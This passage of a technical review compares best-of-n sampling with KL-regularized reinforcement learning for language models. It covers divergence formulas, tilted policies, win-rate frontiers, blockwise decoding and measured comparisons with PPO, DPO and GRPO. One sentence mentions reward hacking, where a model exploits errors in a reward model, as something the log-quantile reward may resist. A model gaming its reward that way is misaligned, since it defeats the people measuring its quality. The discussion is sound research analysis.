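Beirami and colleagues tried their estimator on Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, with four prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. The prompts asked the model to name the capital of France, turn a sentence into a yes/no question, explain the function of a computer motherboard, and give three tips for staying healthy. They sampled at temperature 1 and used the response's log-likelihood under the model as the reward. In a second experiment, the reward was the response's negative length, so shorter answers scored higher.

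For two of the four prompts, including the one about France, the model concentrates its probability on few responses. On these prompts, the new estimate was well below the formula, which was already loose at about n = 20. This is plausible for a short factual question, because if the top-scoring answer has probability one half, the divergence can never exceed 0.693, while the formula gives 2.046 at n = 20. The experiment with length as the reward showed similar trends.

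These tests show that the problem occurs in a real model, but they provide little evidence of how often. The paper describes the prompts as cherry-picked. A log-likelihood reward also gives the highest score to the model's single most probable response, which is the least favourable case for the formula. A reward model trained on human preferences may well favour a longer and much rarer answer. The new estimate was benchmarked against another upper bound, d_n evaluated at the top response's probability, which had to be approximated from 100 samples.

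### Published curves of reward against KL

Researchers who plot best-of-n with the formula measure the reward correctly but place each point too far to the right. The true curve reaches the same reward at a smaller divergence, so the published curves understate how well best-of-n performs at a given divergence. Beirami and colleagues call these curves conservative. In the coin example, best-of-4 has a win rate of 0.719. The formula gives a divergence of 0.636 nats, but the true divergence is 0.459 nats.

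The correction is probably negligible for the early experiments. Stiennon et al. and Gao et al. scored free-form text with reward models that return real numbers, and a summary of several dozen tokens rarely has a probability close to 1/n. Any correction would also favour best-of-n by lowering its estimated KL, so it cannot explain the finding that best-of-n gained more reward per nat than the trained policies.

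The formula's error matters more in comparisons on short answers or pass/fail tasks. Suppose a researcher wants to compare best-of-n with a trained policy that has moved 1.2 nats from the reference. The formula gives n = 8 for equal divergence. But on a pass/fail task where the reference succeeds 10% of the time, best-of-8 has moved only 0.673 nats. A fair comparison would take n = 13, which raises the share of passing answers from 57% to 75%.

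## Is best-of-n the solution of a KL-regularized reinforcement learning problem?

Best-of-n does solve a KL-regularized problem, but usually for a different reward from the one it uses to pick responses. With continuous rewards, π_n is exactly the tilted policy for the logarithm of the reward quantile, for any language model and reward model. For the original reward, the two policies coincide only in special cases, the most useful being pass/fail rewards. Some theorems also show that the two policies converge in the limit of long responses, though in a weaker sense than later papers sometimes suggest.

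### The log-quantile reward

When rewards are continuous, π_n(y) = n · u(y)^(n−1) · π_ref(y). Writing the power of u as an exponential gives

π_n(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((n−1) log u(y)) / (1/n).

This is the formula for a tilted policy with log u(y) as the reward, β = 1/(n−1) and Z = 1/n. The value of Z is right, because the average of u^(n−1) over a uniform u is 1/n. So π_n is the unique maximizer of

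E_π[log u(y)] − KL(π‖π_ref)/(n−1).

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives this result as the basis for a method that trains a model to imitate best-of-n. The number of draws n corresponds to β = 1/(n − 1), so best-of-2 has β = 1 and best-of-16 has β = 1/15. Other values of β give policies that no whole number of draws produces. For instance, at β = 2 the density ratio is 1.5·√u.

The maximum of the objective is β log Z = −log n/(n−1). Since no policy can exceed it, every policy π satisfies

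KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ log n + (n−1) E_π[log u(y)],

with equality only for π_n. Best-of-n therefore has the highest expected log quantile of any policy with the same KL divergence. The reference policy has an expected log quantile of −1, and best-of-16 raises it to −1/16 at a cost of 1.835 nats. Any other policy that gets this high must move further from π_ref.

Any policy that can produce every response is the tilted policy for the reward β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so the existence of a suitable reward is not interesting by itself. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) notes that π_n is not the optimum of the usual objective. It obtains π_n in a similar way, using an objective that rewards a response's log-probability under π_n and adds an entropy term. The log quantile tells us more because its formula does not contain n, so one reward covers every best-of-n policy. That reward depends only on how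 the responses rank.

### The correction for finite sets

With finitely many responses and no ties, π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n, where F and F⁻ are the probabilities that a reference draw scores no higher than y and strictly lower than y. Their difference is π_ref(y), so factoring the difference of powers gives

π_n(y) = π_ref(y) · F(y)^(n−1) · C_n(y), with C_n(y) = 1 + F⁻/F + (F⁻/F)² + … + (F⁻/F)^(n−1).

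Sessa and colleagues conclude that π_n is still a tilted policy with β = 1/(n−1), but for the reward

log F(y) + log C_n(y)/(n−1).

The factor C_n accounts for the chance of drawing the same response more than once. It is 1 for the worst response, which best-of-n returns only if all n draws produce it, and close to n for a good response that the model rarely produces. The added term is at most (log n)/(n−1), which is 0.693 at n = 2, 0.185 at n = 16 and 0.047 at n = 100.

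In the earlier example of three responses with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, tilting by log F alone would give the best response a probability of 0.14 at n = 2, compared with 0.19 under best-of-2. The correction also makes the reward depend on n. The best response's reward exceeds the middle one's by 0.460 at n = 2 and by 0.420 at n = 3, and the difference approaches −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105 as n grows. For a real model whose responses are all very unlikely, C_n is close to n for nearly every response, so the correction adds about the same constant to nearly every reward and has little effect on the solution.

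### What a logarithmic reward favours

The logarithm is much steeper near zero than near one. Moving a response from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds 0.693 to its log quantile, as much as moving it from the median to the top. Moving it from the 90th percentile to the top adds only 0.105.

A policy that always returns a median response has a win rate of ½, and so does one that returns a response from the 1st percentile half the time and from the 99th percentile the other half. The expected log quantile is −0.69 for the first policy and −2.31 for the second, and the second is lower almost entirely because of its 1st-percentile responses. For policies that are optimal for win rate, the reward is the quantile u itself, so a gain of one percentile adds the same reward everywhere on the scale.

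Sessa and colleagues infer that the log-quantile reward pushes a model to avoid bad responses more than to seek out the best ones. They conjecture, but don't prove, that this and the reward's dependence on rank alone make it more robust to reward hacking, where a model exploits errors in the reward model. But the reward's effect also depends on β, and the small β that goes with a large n magnifies small differences in log u. At n = 16, best-of-n multiplies the probability of the very best response by a factor nearly five times as large as for a response at the 90th percentile.

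### When the original reward gives the same policy

Best-of-n and the tilted policy each multiply π_ref(y) by an increasing function of the reward, so they agree only if the two functions do:

n · u(y)^(n−1) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = b + β(n−1) log u(y), where b = β log(nZ). The original reward must already be the log quantile, apart from its scale and an added constant. Since u(y) is the share of reference responses with reward at most r(y), this fixes the distribution of rewards under π_ref. The share with reward at most l must be

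P(l) = exp((l − b)/(β(n−1))) for l ≤ b,

and b is the highest possible reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient when n is at least 2 and rewards never tie. They write it as exp(β′(l − b)/(n−1)), where β′ multiplies the reward in the tilted policy and so equals 1/β here.

Best-of-n is the tilted policy at β exactly when the amount by which a response's reward falls short of the maximum follows an exponential distribution with mean β(n−1). If the mean shortfall is 3, half of all responses are within 2.1 points of the maximum, and 5% are more than 9 points below it. Best-of-4 is then the tilted policy at β = 1, and best-of-16 is the tilted policy at β = 0.2. If the condition holds for one n, it holds for every n, with a different β for each.

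Such a distribution has its peak at the maximum reward, which would be a strange pattern for a reward model's scores. Normally distributed rewards, for example, never satisfy the condition. We can work out how far apart the two policies are in that case. A policy's J_β falls below the maximum by β KL(π‖π*_β), so if π_n and π*_β have the same divergence from π_ref, the penalties cancel and

KL(π_n‖π*_β) = (E_{π*_β}[r] − E_{π_n}[r])/β.

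If rewards under π_ref are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, tilting moves the mean to 1/β, leaves the standard deviation at 1 and gives a KL divergence from π_ref of 1/(2β²) nats. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.835 nats from π_ref, and the tilted policy with the same divergence has 1/β = 1.916. The mean reward of best-of-16 is 1.766, which is 0.150 lower than the tilted policy's, so KL(π_16‖π*_β) = 1.916 × 0.150 ≈ 0.287 nats. The same calculation gives 0.036 for n = 2, 0.488 for n = 100 and 0.675 for n = 1,000. The two policies differ more as n grows because best-of-n narrows the spread of rewards (to a standard deviation of about 0.54 at n = 16) and tilting does not.

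The theorem does not cover finite sets of responses, because two draws can be the same response. Balasundaram and Rameshwar study d equally likely responses with the logarithmic reward that would give exact agreement in the continuous case. For fixed n ≥ 4, the KL divergence between the two policies is about n/(8(n−2)d²). With n = 10 and 100 responses, that is about 0.000016.

With a finite set of responses, best-of-n can also match a tilted policy exactly if the rewards have the right spacing. In the three-response example, best-of-2 does so if the gap between the worst and middle rewards is 3.02 times the gap between the middle and best. Best-of-3 needs a ratio of 3.05, so unlike in the continuous case, an exact match at one n does not imply a match at the next.

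### Pass/fail rewards

When the reward has only two values, pass and fail, best-of-n and tilting give the same policy if their pass rates match. Let p be the share of reference responses that pass. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it returns a passing response with probability μ = 1 − (1−p)^n, and it keeps the relative probabilities that π_ref gives to responses within the passing group and within the failing group. Tilting also keeps these relative probabilities, because it multiplies the probabilities of all passing responses by one factor and those of all failing responses by another.

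Dymetman gives the β at which a tilted policy reaches a pass rate μ:

1/β = log(μ/(1−μ)) + log((1−p)/p).

Substituting the pass rate of best-of-n gives

exp(1/β) = (1 − (1−p)^n) / (p(1−p)^(n−1)).

The matching β depends on p, and p varies from prompt to prompt. The values for n = 8 are as follows.

| Reference pass rate | Pass rate of best-of-8 | Matching 1/β | Matching β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.077 | 2.12 | 0.473 |
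| 0.1 | 0.570 | 2.48 | 0.404 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 5.54 | 0.180 |
| 0.9 | 0.99999999 | 16.22 | 0.062 |

On very hard prompts, 1/β approaches log n, which is 2.08 here. On easy prompts, 1/β grows quickly, because best-of-8 hardly ever fails and matching its failure rate requires an extreme tilt.

Ordinary KL-regularized training uses one β for all prompts, so its optimal policy differs from best-of-n even though the two have the same form on each prompt. Suppose half the prompts have a reference pass rate of 10% and half have 50%. Best-of-8 has an average pass rate of 78.3%, with an average divergence of 0.670 nats. A tilted policy with a single β reaches 79.3% at the same average divergence, because it diverges more on the hard prompts than best-of-8 does.

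*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds a similar pattern when the objective is the probability that at least one of k independent responses passes, minus β times the KL divergence. With pass/fail rewards, the optimum is also a tilted policy whose effective β varies by prompt.

### Long responses

Yang and colleagues looked for a setting in which the two policies agree without a special reward distribution. In their model, the reference policy draws the m tokens of a response independently from the same distribution, and the response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The tilted policy then also draws its tokens independently, from a tilted version of that distribution.

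Best-of-n doesn't preserve independence between token positions, even in small cases. In an example with a three-token vocabulary, two-token responses and n = 2, best-of-2 puts the highest-reward token in each position 33.4% of the time. If the positions were independent, that token would fill both 11.2% of the time, but it does so only 7.8% of the time.

The theorem lets the number of draws grow exponentially with length, n = exp(mδ), and gives the tilted policy a budget of δ nats per token, or mδ in total. It states that

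KL(π_n‖π*_β)/m → 0 as m → ∞.

The proof first shows that the two policies get the same reward per token. A response's profile is the share of each token in it. By Sanov's theorem, a standard result on rare events, the probability that a reference response has a given profile is roughly exp(−mk), where k is the KL divergence of the profile from the token distribution. With exp(mδ) draws, we expect about exp(m(δ−k)) responses with that profile. If m = 100 and δ = 0.1, a profile with k = 0.05 should appear about 150 times among the 22,000 draws, while one with k = 0.15 will probably not appear at all. The draws contain nearly every profile with k below δ and almost none with k above it. Best-of-n picks the profile with the highest reward among those that appear, which amounts to maximizing reward subject to a KL limit of δ per token. The tilted token distribution solves the same problem, so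 the selected response's profile converges to it.

The other half of the proof shows that best-of-n and the tilted policy have similar distributions because their expected rewards are similar. If a policy π stays within the tilted policy's KL budget and its expected reward is lower by ε, the identity used above for normal rewards becomes the inequality KL(π‖π*_β) ≤ ε/β. Best-of-n stays within the budget because its divergence is at most log n = mδ. The difference in reward per token goes to zero and β stays fixed, so the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted policy also goes to zero.

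Real language models don't draw tokens independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. A state can hold the last several tokens, so the extension covers any model with a limited context window, provided the chain can eventually get from any state to any other and doesn't run in a fixed cycle. The tilted policy is also a Markov chain, with transition probabilities that change with position but approach constant values far from the end of the response. The rest of the proof follows the same plan but counts transitions between states instead of tokens.

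Their reward is still a sum of local terms, each depending on two neighbouring states, such as a penalty for repeating a phrase. The rewards people usually use with best-of-n, such as a score for the accuracy of a whole summary, generally don't have this form.

### The limits of the asymptotic result

The required number of draws soon becomes impractical. At δ = 0.1, a response of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 draws, and one of 500 tokens needs about 5 × 10²¹. In practice, people normally keep n fixed regardless of response length. The per-token result is then trivial, because KL(π_n‖π_ref) is at most log n, so even the divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy goes to zero when divided by the length m. The total divergence between best-of-n and the KL-regularized optimum does not go to zero. For best-of-16 it should settle near the 0.287 nats calculated above, because the sum of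 many independent token rewards is close to normal.

When n grows exponentially, the theorem is nontrivial because KL(π_n‖π_ref) per token stays near δ, but the theorem still controls only the divergence per token. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* omits "per token" when its introduction describes the divergence between the policies as "vanishingly small", and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* omits it when citing the result as showing that the policies are "asymptotically close".

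The total divergence can grow with length. It is easy to calculate when token rewards are normally distributed, although the theorem's finite vocabulary excludes that case. With δ = 0.1, KL(π_n‖π*_β) rises from about 0.9 nats for 100 tokens to about 2.0 nats for 1,000, while the divergence per token falls from 0.009 to 0.002. The total grows because the spread of the total reward increases with the square root of the length under the tilted policy but stays roughly constant for the best of exp(mδ) draws. The two reward distributions therefore become less alike, even as their averages per token converge.

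Because of the same difference, a conjecture at the end of the paper by Yang and colleagues fails for low rewards. They proposed that the probabilities of unusually high and low rewards decay at the same exponential rates under both policies. A later calculation by Balasundaram and Rameshwar for the Markov case shows that best-of-n falls clearly short of its typical reward per token with probability at most about exp(−exp(γm)) for some γ > 0, because every one of the exponentially many draws must fall short. Under the tilted policy, the probability of such a shortfall decreases only like exp(−cm) for some constant c.

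### Numerical evidence for small cases

Yang and colleagues also compared the policies numerically without relying on long responses. In their three-token example, with responses of length 10 and n ≈ 3, the average token shares under best-of-n were already very close to the tilted policy's. Average shares are a weak test, though, because very different distributions over whole responses can have the same averages.

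They report a stronger result in their concluding remarks. They drew a reference distribution and a reward at random over an alphabet of K outputs and gave both policies the same KL budget. For K above 1,000, KL(π_n‖π*_β) was below 0.01 for every n from 1 to 1,000. For K below 10, it was below 0.5.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper does not describe how the random distributions were drawn. In its set-up, the reward of an output is the logarithm of its probability under a second distribution, q. A simple way to draw q is to give each output an independent uniform random number and divide each number by the total. The reward is then the logarithm of a uniform number plus a constant, which is the distribution that Balasundaram and Rameshwar's condition requires. That choice would produce near-perfect agreement, at least when n is small compared with K.

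Exponential random numbers are another natural choice because they make every possible q equally likely. For a very large alphabet, the divergence between the policies would then be about 0.011 at n = 2 and about 0.45 at n = 1,000.

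## How close does best-of-n come to the best win rate at a given KL divergence?

Best-of-n falls less than one percentage point short of the highest win rate that any policy can reach at the same KL divergence, and the gap shrinks toward zero as n grows. Gui and colleagues derived this for continuous rewards. The result assumes that the same reward model is used to select the response and to decide which response wins, and that KL divergence is the only penalty.

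### The policy with the highest win rate

Without ties, the policy with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence is the tilted policy with the quantile u as its reward:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(c·u(y)) / Z, with c = 1/β.

Under π_ref, u is uniform between 0 and 1, so Z is the integral of e^(cu) over that interval, which is (e^c − 1)/c. The quantile of a response from the optimal policy then has density c·e^(cu)/(e^c − 1). Integrating u against this density by parts gives the win rate:

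W(c) = e^c/(e^c − 1) − 1/c.

The logarithm of the density ratio is cu − log Z, and its average is the divergence:

KL(c) = c·W(c) − log((e^c − 1)/c).

As c rises from zero, the win rate rises from ½ towards 1. Neither formula depends on the prompt, the language model or the reward model. With many prompts and a limit on the average divergence, the same c is optimal for every prompt, and the divergence is the same for every prompt, as it is under best-of-n.

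### Best-of-n at the same divergence

Beirami and colleagues show without an integral that the win rate of best-of-n is n/(n+1). Suppose we draw n+1 responses from π_ref, give the first n to best-of-n, and use the last as the reference policy's response. Best-of-n loses only if the last response is the best of all n+1, which happens with probability 1/(n+1) because the draws are interchangeable.

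To compare the two policies, we choose c so that KL(c) equals log n − (n−1)/n. The last column of the table shows a third policy, the tilted policy for the original reward when rewards are normally distributed. Its win rate is Φ(√KL), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| n | KL | Matching c | Best-of-n | Highest possible | Tilted by a normal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
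| 2 | 0.193 | 2.29 | 0.6667 | 0.6759 | 0.6698 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 4.92 | 0.8000 | 0.8040 | 0.7875 |
| 8 | 1.204 | 9.05 | 0.8889 | 0.8897 | 0.8638 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 17.03 | 0.9412 | 0.9413 | 0.9122 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 101.01 | 0.9901 | 0.9901 | 0.9714 |

Best-of-n falls furthest below the best win rate at the same KL divergence when n = 2, where the shortfall is 0.9 percentage points. Best-of-2 has a win rate of two thirds at a KL divergence of 0.193 nats, and the optimal policy reaches that win rate at 0.173 nats. For larger n, the shortfall is roughly 1/(2n³).

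The two policies are very close because they weight the best responses almost identically. Best-of-n weights a response at quantile u by u^(n−1), or exp((n−1) log u). Near u = 1, log u is almost exactly u − 1, so this weight is approximately exponential in u, like the optimal policy's. When n is large, most responses that best-of-n returns come from that region. The difference is easier to see at n = 2, where the density of the quantile runs from 0 to 2 under best-of-2 and from 0.26 to 2.55 under the optimal policy, which gives more probability to both the very worst and the very best responses.

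The two distributions also converge as n grows. The KL divergence between them is c times the difference in win rate, by the same identity that gave 0.287 nats for best-of-16 with normal rewards. Here it is only 0.021 nats at n = 2 and 0.002 nats at n = 16.

For a normal reward (last column), best-of-n has a higher win rate than the tilted policy from n = 3 onwards, even though the tilted policy is the exact optimum of ordinary KL-regularized training. A plot of win rate against KL can therefore show best-of-n ahead of a trained model even when nothing went wrong in training, because the model was trained to maximize expected reward rather than win rate.

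### Ties and small sets of responses

For finite sets of responses, Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n+1) is an upper bound on the win rate, with ties counting half. The argument from n+1 draws also gives the exact correction. Suppose k of the n+1 draws share the highest reward. If k = 1, best-of-n loses with probability 1/(n+1). If k is 2 or more, the reference policy's draw is among the top ones with probability k/(n+1), and the resulting tie costs best-of-n half a win. A two-way tie therefore costs 2/(n+1) · ½ = 1/(n+1), the same as no tie at all. Only ties among three or more of the best draws lower the win rate:

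n/(n+1) − win rate = E[max(k − 2, 0)] / (2(n+1)).

In the coin example at n = 2, all three draws are the same a quarter of the time, so the correction is 0.25/6 ≈ 0.042 and the win rate is 0.625.

Beirami and colleagues bound the correction to the n/(n+1) win rate by (n−1)/2 times the sum of squared response probabilities. If every response has probability below one in a million, the win rate of best-of-100 is within 0.00005 of 100/101. When rewards tie, the sum must be over distinct rewards instead of distinct responses, as with the KL bound. The correction approaches ε/2 as n grows, where ε is the probability that π_ref gives to the best response. No policy can have a win rate above 1 − ε/2, because the reference policy also produces the best response with probability ε, and a tie counts as half a win.

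The correction can be large when rewards are pass/fail. In the earlier example where 10% of programs pass, best-of-8 has a win rate of 0.735, while n/(n+1) is 0.889. For a single prompt, still no policy has a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, because best-of-n is a tilted policy when the reward has only two values.

The example of three responses with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 lies between these cases. The calibrated reward of a response is the midpoint of its interval of quantiles, which gives 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95. (Beirami and colleagues use the same example but print 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, which does not agree with their own definition.) Best-of-2 has a win rate of

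0.09 · 0.15 + 0.72 · 0.6 + 0.19 · 0.95 = 0.626.

Its divergence is 0.145 nats. Tilting by the calibrated reward reaches the same divergence at c ≈ 2.28.

| Response | Reference | Best-of-2 | Win-rate optimum at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.116 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.720 | 0.645 |
| Best | 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.239 |
| Win rate | 0.5 | 0.626 | 0.632 |

The win rates of best-of-2 and the optimal policy differ by about half a percentage point, but best-of-2 returns the middle response 72% of the time and the optimal policy 65% of the time. A policy with a near-optimal win rate can therefore still differ noticeably from the optimal policy in how often users see each response.

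How ties are counted can matter more than which of these policies is used. Gui and colleagues count a tie in reward as a full win. In this example, that gives best-of-2 a win rate of 0.865, compared with only 0.387 if ties count as losses. Gui and colleagues prove that n/(n+1) always lies between these two win rates.

### A ceiling for every set of responses

The frontier for continuous rewards is also an upper bound on the win rate when the set of responses is finite. Spreading a policy's probability for each response evenly over that response's interval of quantiles gives a density on [0, 1]. This density's KL divergence from the uniform density equals the policy's divergence from π_ref, and its mean equals the policy's win rate. The frontier bounds the mean of any density with a given divergence, so it also bounds the policy's win rate.

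Beirami and colleagues conjectured a slightly lower ceiling for best-of-n. They proposed that on a finite set, best-of-n never rises above the curve that it traces with continuous rewards:

KL = log(W/(1−W)) + 1/W − 2.

The conjecture is false as stated. Suppose there are four responses with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, from worst to best. Best-of-2 returns them with probabilities 0.16, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, which gives a win rate of 0.652 and a divergence of 0.1592 nats. On the conjectured curve, that win rate requires 0.1616 nats. At the same divergence, best-of-2 exceeds the curve by about a tenth of a percentage point in win rate, and the same can happen for any n. Suppose the worst response has probability a and all the others are very unlikely. Compared with spreading that probability a over many very unlikely responses, putting it on one response lowers the divergence by an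 amount proportional to a^n and the win rate by an amount proportional to a^(n+1). For small a, the reduction in divergence outweighs the reduction in win rate.

This makes little difference, since the proven frontier is never more than one percentage point above the conjectured curve. Beirami and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on the trade-off by combining their corrections to the win rate and to the KL formula. The bounds are tight when every response is rare but uninformative in small examples. For the three responses above, the lower bound on the win rate of best-of-2 is 0.437, which is below the reference policy's win rate.

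### Blockwise best-of-n

Best-of-n needs many draws to reach a high win rate, and the user has to wait for all of them to finish. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reduces both the number of draws and the wait with blockwise best-of-n, which selects after each block of tokens instead of after whole responses, so the first tokens can reach the user after one block.

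An ordinary reward model scores only complete responses, so the method needs a second model, a prefix scorer, to score partial ones. The prefix scorer estimates the average reward the response would get if the unchanged language model finished it. Mudgal and colleagues train it in two ways. One uses the final reward of a sampled response as the target for each of its prefixes. The other, CD-Q, uses the scorer's own average prediction one token later as the target, except at the end of the response, where the target is the true reward.

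The cleanest test of blockwise selection with CD-Q rewarded longer replies in Reddit conversations, because length can be measured without error. With n = 6, it reached nearly the same length and divergence as ordinary best-of-50. This is consistent with about three selections per reply, since the formula allows at most 0.958 nats for each choice among six, or about 2.9 nats for three, and gives 2.93 nats for best-of-50. Three choices among six also cover 6³ = 216 combinations of blocks, while requiring far less generated text than 50 full replies.

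On less mechanical rewards, however, blockwise selection did not match ordinary best-of-n at the same divergence. This was true for helpful and harmless dialogue and for summaries of Reddit posts. Poorer scoring is a plausible reason, since the prefix scorers picked the preferred response in about 63% of test pairs from the dialogue data, compared with 71% for the full reward model. Smaller blocks generally made the trade-off between win rate and divergence worse. Part of that may be an artefact, because Mudgal and colleagues had to plot blockwise methods using an upper bound on their divergence, which grows with the number of blocks.

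### Measured comparisons with trained models

The early measurements come from models that are several years old. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n gains more reward per nat of KL divergence than reinforcement learning, but their main comparison used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the trained policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, so the main comparison understated the proxy reward that reinforcement learning can achieve.

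Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) made this comparison more carefully in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained a separate policy for each strength of the penalty, roughly to convergence, noting that a checkpoint from partway through a run may have a lower reward than another policy with the same divergence. They compared these policies with best-of-n, using n up to 64 for summaries and up to 32 for dialogue. Mudgal and colleagues cite these experiments, along with those of Gao and colleagues, as showing that best-of-n has a better trade-off.

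Mudgal and colleagues compared best-of-n with methods including PPO with a KL penalty and two that learn from pairs of responses, direct preference optimization (DPO) and identity preference optimization (IPO). They varied the strength of regularization for each. Best-of-n had a better trade-off than PPO on length, and it did best on dialogue and summarization, where a larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged the win rate.

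In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) found similar results using expected reward instead of win rate. They compared best-of-n with PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a safety dataset and on Reddit summaries. They estimated the highest reward possible at each divergence by reweighting samples from the reference model. Best-of-n followed the estimated limit closely, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it.

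Two features of this experiment favour best-of-n. Each PPO or GRPO point is a checkpoint, so the comparison is open to the objection that Eisenstein and colleagues raised. The estimated limit also tends to be too low at large divergences, because reweighting m samples cannot produce a reward above the highest reward among them or a divergence above log m. These features make the size of the trained models' deficit uncertain, but they don't eliminate it.

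Trained policies can also move too far from the reference model for a comparison with best-of-n to be possible. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a GRPO policy, trained on several rewards at once, with an estimated divergence of 336 nats. Best-of-n would need about e^337 draws to reach that divergence. A model distilled from blockwise decoding had a divergence of only 8.5 nats and scored higher than the GRPO policy on the worst of the rewards (1.00 against 0.78).

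### Changes that KL divergence misses

KL divergence is a rough measure, which Gui and colleagues consider a weakness of methods that explicitly penalize it. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, for dialogue and summarization with DPO, IPO and a method that imitates best-of-n. The DPO and IPO models with win rates comparable to those of the best-of-n imitation nearly doubled the average response length, but the estimated KL divergence did not reflect these large differences in length.

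Best-of-n limits such side effects by never making any response more than n times as likely. It does not prevent them when the reward model gives higher scores to responses that have them. Mudgal and colleagues found that selecting blocks for helpfulness and harmlessness lengthened replies. They had to add a length penalty to stop this, and the penalty lowered the win rate.

### Who decides which response wins

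When the reward model that selects the response also judges it, best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n+1) by definition. This holds even if the reward model scores responses at random. With any other judge, the win rate depends on how often that judge agrees with the reward model.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* bounds how much the win rate of best-of-n can differ between two reward models. The difference is at most n times the probability that the models disagree about which of two random reference responses is better, because best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference model. If the models disagree on 2% of pairs, a best-of-16 win rate of 0.94 under one could be as low as 0.62 under the other.

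Eisenstein and colleagues measured disagreements of this kind. They trained reward models that had similar accuracy on held-out preferences but were built on separately pretrained language models. When choosing the best of 16 responses, two such reward models made different choices more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue. Each also scored the other's choices well below its own. Win rates from an independent judge like PaLM 2-L are therefore more informative than those from the selecting model, but the theorem no longer gives the frontier for that judge.

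### The cost of n draws

The frontier of win rate against KL divergence doesn't account for computation. Best-of-n loses to a single reference response with probability 1/(n+1), so halving that probability takes about twice as many draws. A win rate of 90% takes 9 draws per response, 95% takes 19 and 99% takes 99. A model trained to the same point on the frontier would need only one draw per response.

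Other procedures look better when computation is a tighter limit than KL divergence. Drawing until a response clears a fixed reward threshold has a worse trade-off against KL than best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues find that it raises reward more for a given number of draws. Training the model first can also reduce the number of draws needed. Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise selection to a model already trained with DPO, with training and selection each contributing about 2.5 nats. The combination with n = 8 had a trade-off similar to blockwise selection alone with n = 32.

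## How much reward does best-of-n gain for its KL divergence?

How much reward best-of-n gains for its KL divergence depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution, meaning how often π_ref produces responses that score far above average. Best-of-16 achieves 92% of the largest increase in expected reward possible at its KL divergence if rewards are normally distributed, and 72% if they are exponentially distributed. The near-optimal win rate of best-of-n does not determine how much reward it gains, because a win counts the same whatever the margin. A response at the 99.99th percentile has a win rate about one percentage point higher than a response at the 99th, but its reward could be slightly higher or a thousand times as high.

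### The square-root bound

In early experiments, average reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* recounts. Mroueh, in work later published with Apoorva Nitsure, proved that growth of this kind is a ceiling for every policy, whatever the training method. The proof needs one condition on the rewards under π_ref. If their mean is μ, they are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ when

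log E_{π_ref}[exp(λ(r − μ))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ.

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, so the condition roughly says that extreme rewards are no more common than under that normal distribution. Rewards confined to an interval of length b always satisfy it with σ = b/2. Every policy π then obeys

E_π[r] − μ ≤ σ√(2 KL(π‖π_ref)).

The proof starts from the fact that no policy's KL-regularized objective exceeds β log Z. Subtracting μ and writing λ for 1/β gives

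E_π[r] − μ ≤ KL/λ + (1/λ) log E_{π_ref}[exp(λ(r − μ))] ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.

This inequality holds for every positive λ. Its right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 KL)/σ, where each of the two terms equals σ√(KL/2), so the bound is their sum, σ√(2 KL).

A policy can be optimal without reaching this bound. In the earlier example where 10% of programs pass their tests, best-of-8 raises the pass rate by 0.47 at a divergence of 0.673 nats. The bound with σ = ½ is 0.58, but no policy can reach it at that divergence, because best-of-n is a tilted policy when rewards are pass/fail, and a tilted policy gains the most reward possible for its divergence.

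### Normal and exponential rewards

For normally distributed rewards, the tilted policy attains the bound, since it gains σ²/β in reward at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats. Best-of-n gains σ times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 91% to 93% of the bound for n from 2 to 100. With 16 draws, best-of-n has a divergence of 1.835 nats. It needs 23 draws to match the tilted policy's gain at that divergence, which raises its own divergence to 2.18 nats.

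At a KL divergence of 1.835 nats, the tilted policy has a higher average reward than best-of-16 but a lower win rate, because it returns both very good and mediocre responses more often. It returns a response whose reward is more than three standard deviations above the reference mean 14% of the time, compared with 2% for best-of-16. It returns one less than half a standard deviation above the mean 8% of the time, compared with 0.3%.

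If rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the probability of a reward above t is e^(−t). The best of n draws then has an expected reward of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 1/2 + … + 1/n above the reference mean. The tilted policy's rewards are also exponential, with mean 1/(1−λ), and its KL divergence from the reference is g − log(1+g) nats when its gain is g. The table compares the gains at equal divergence for exponential rewards and for normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1.

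| n | KL | Normal: best-of-n | Normal: highest possible | Exponential: best-of-n | Exponential: highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.564 | 0.622 | 0.500 | 0.756 |
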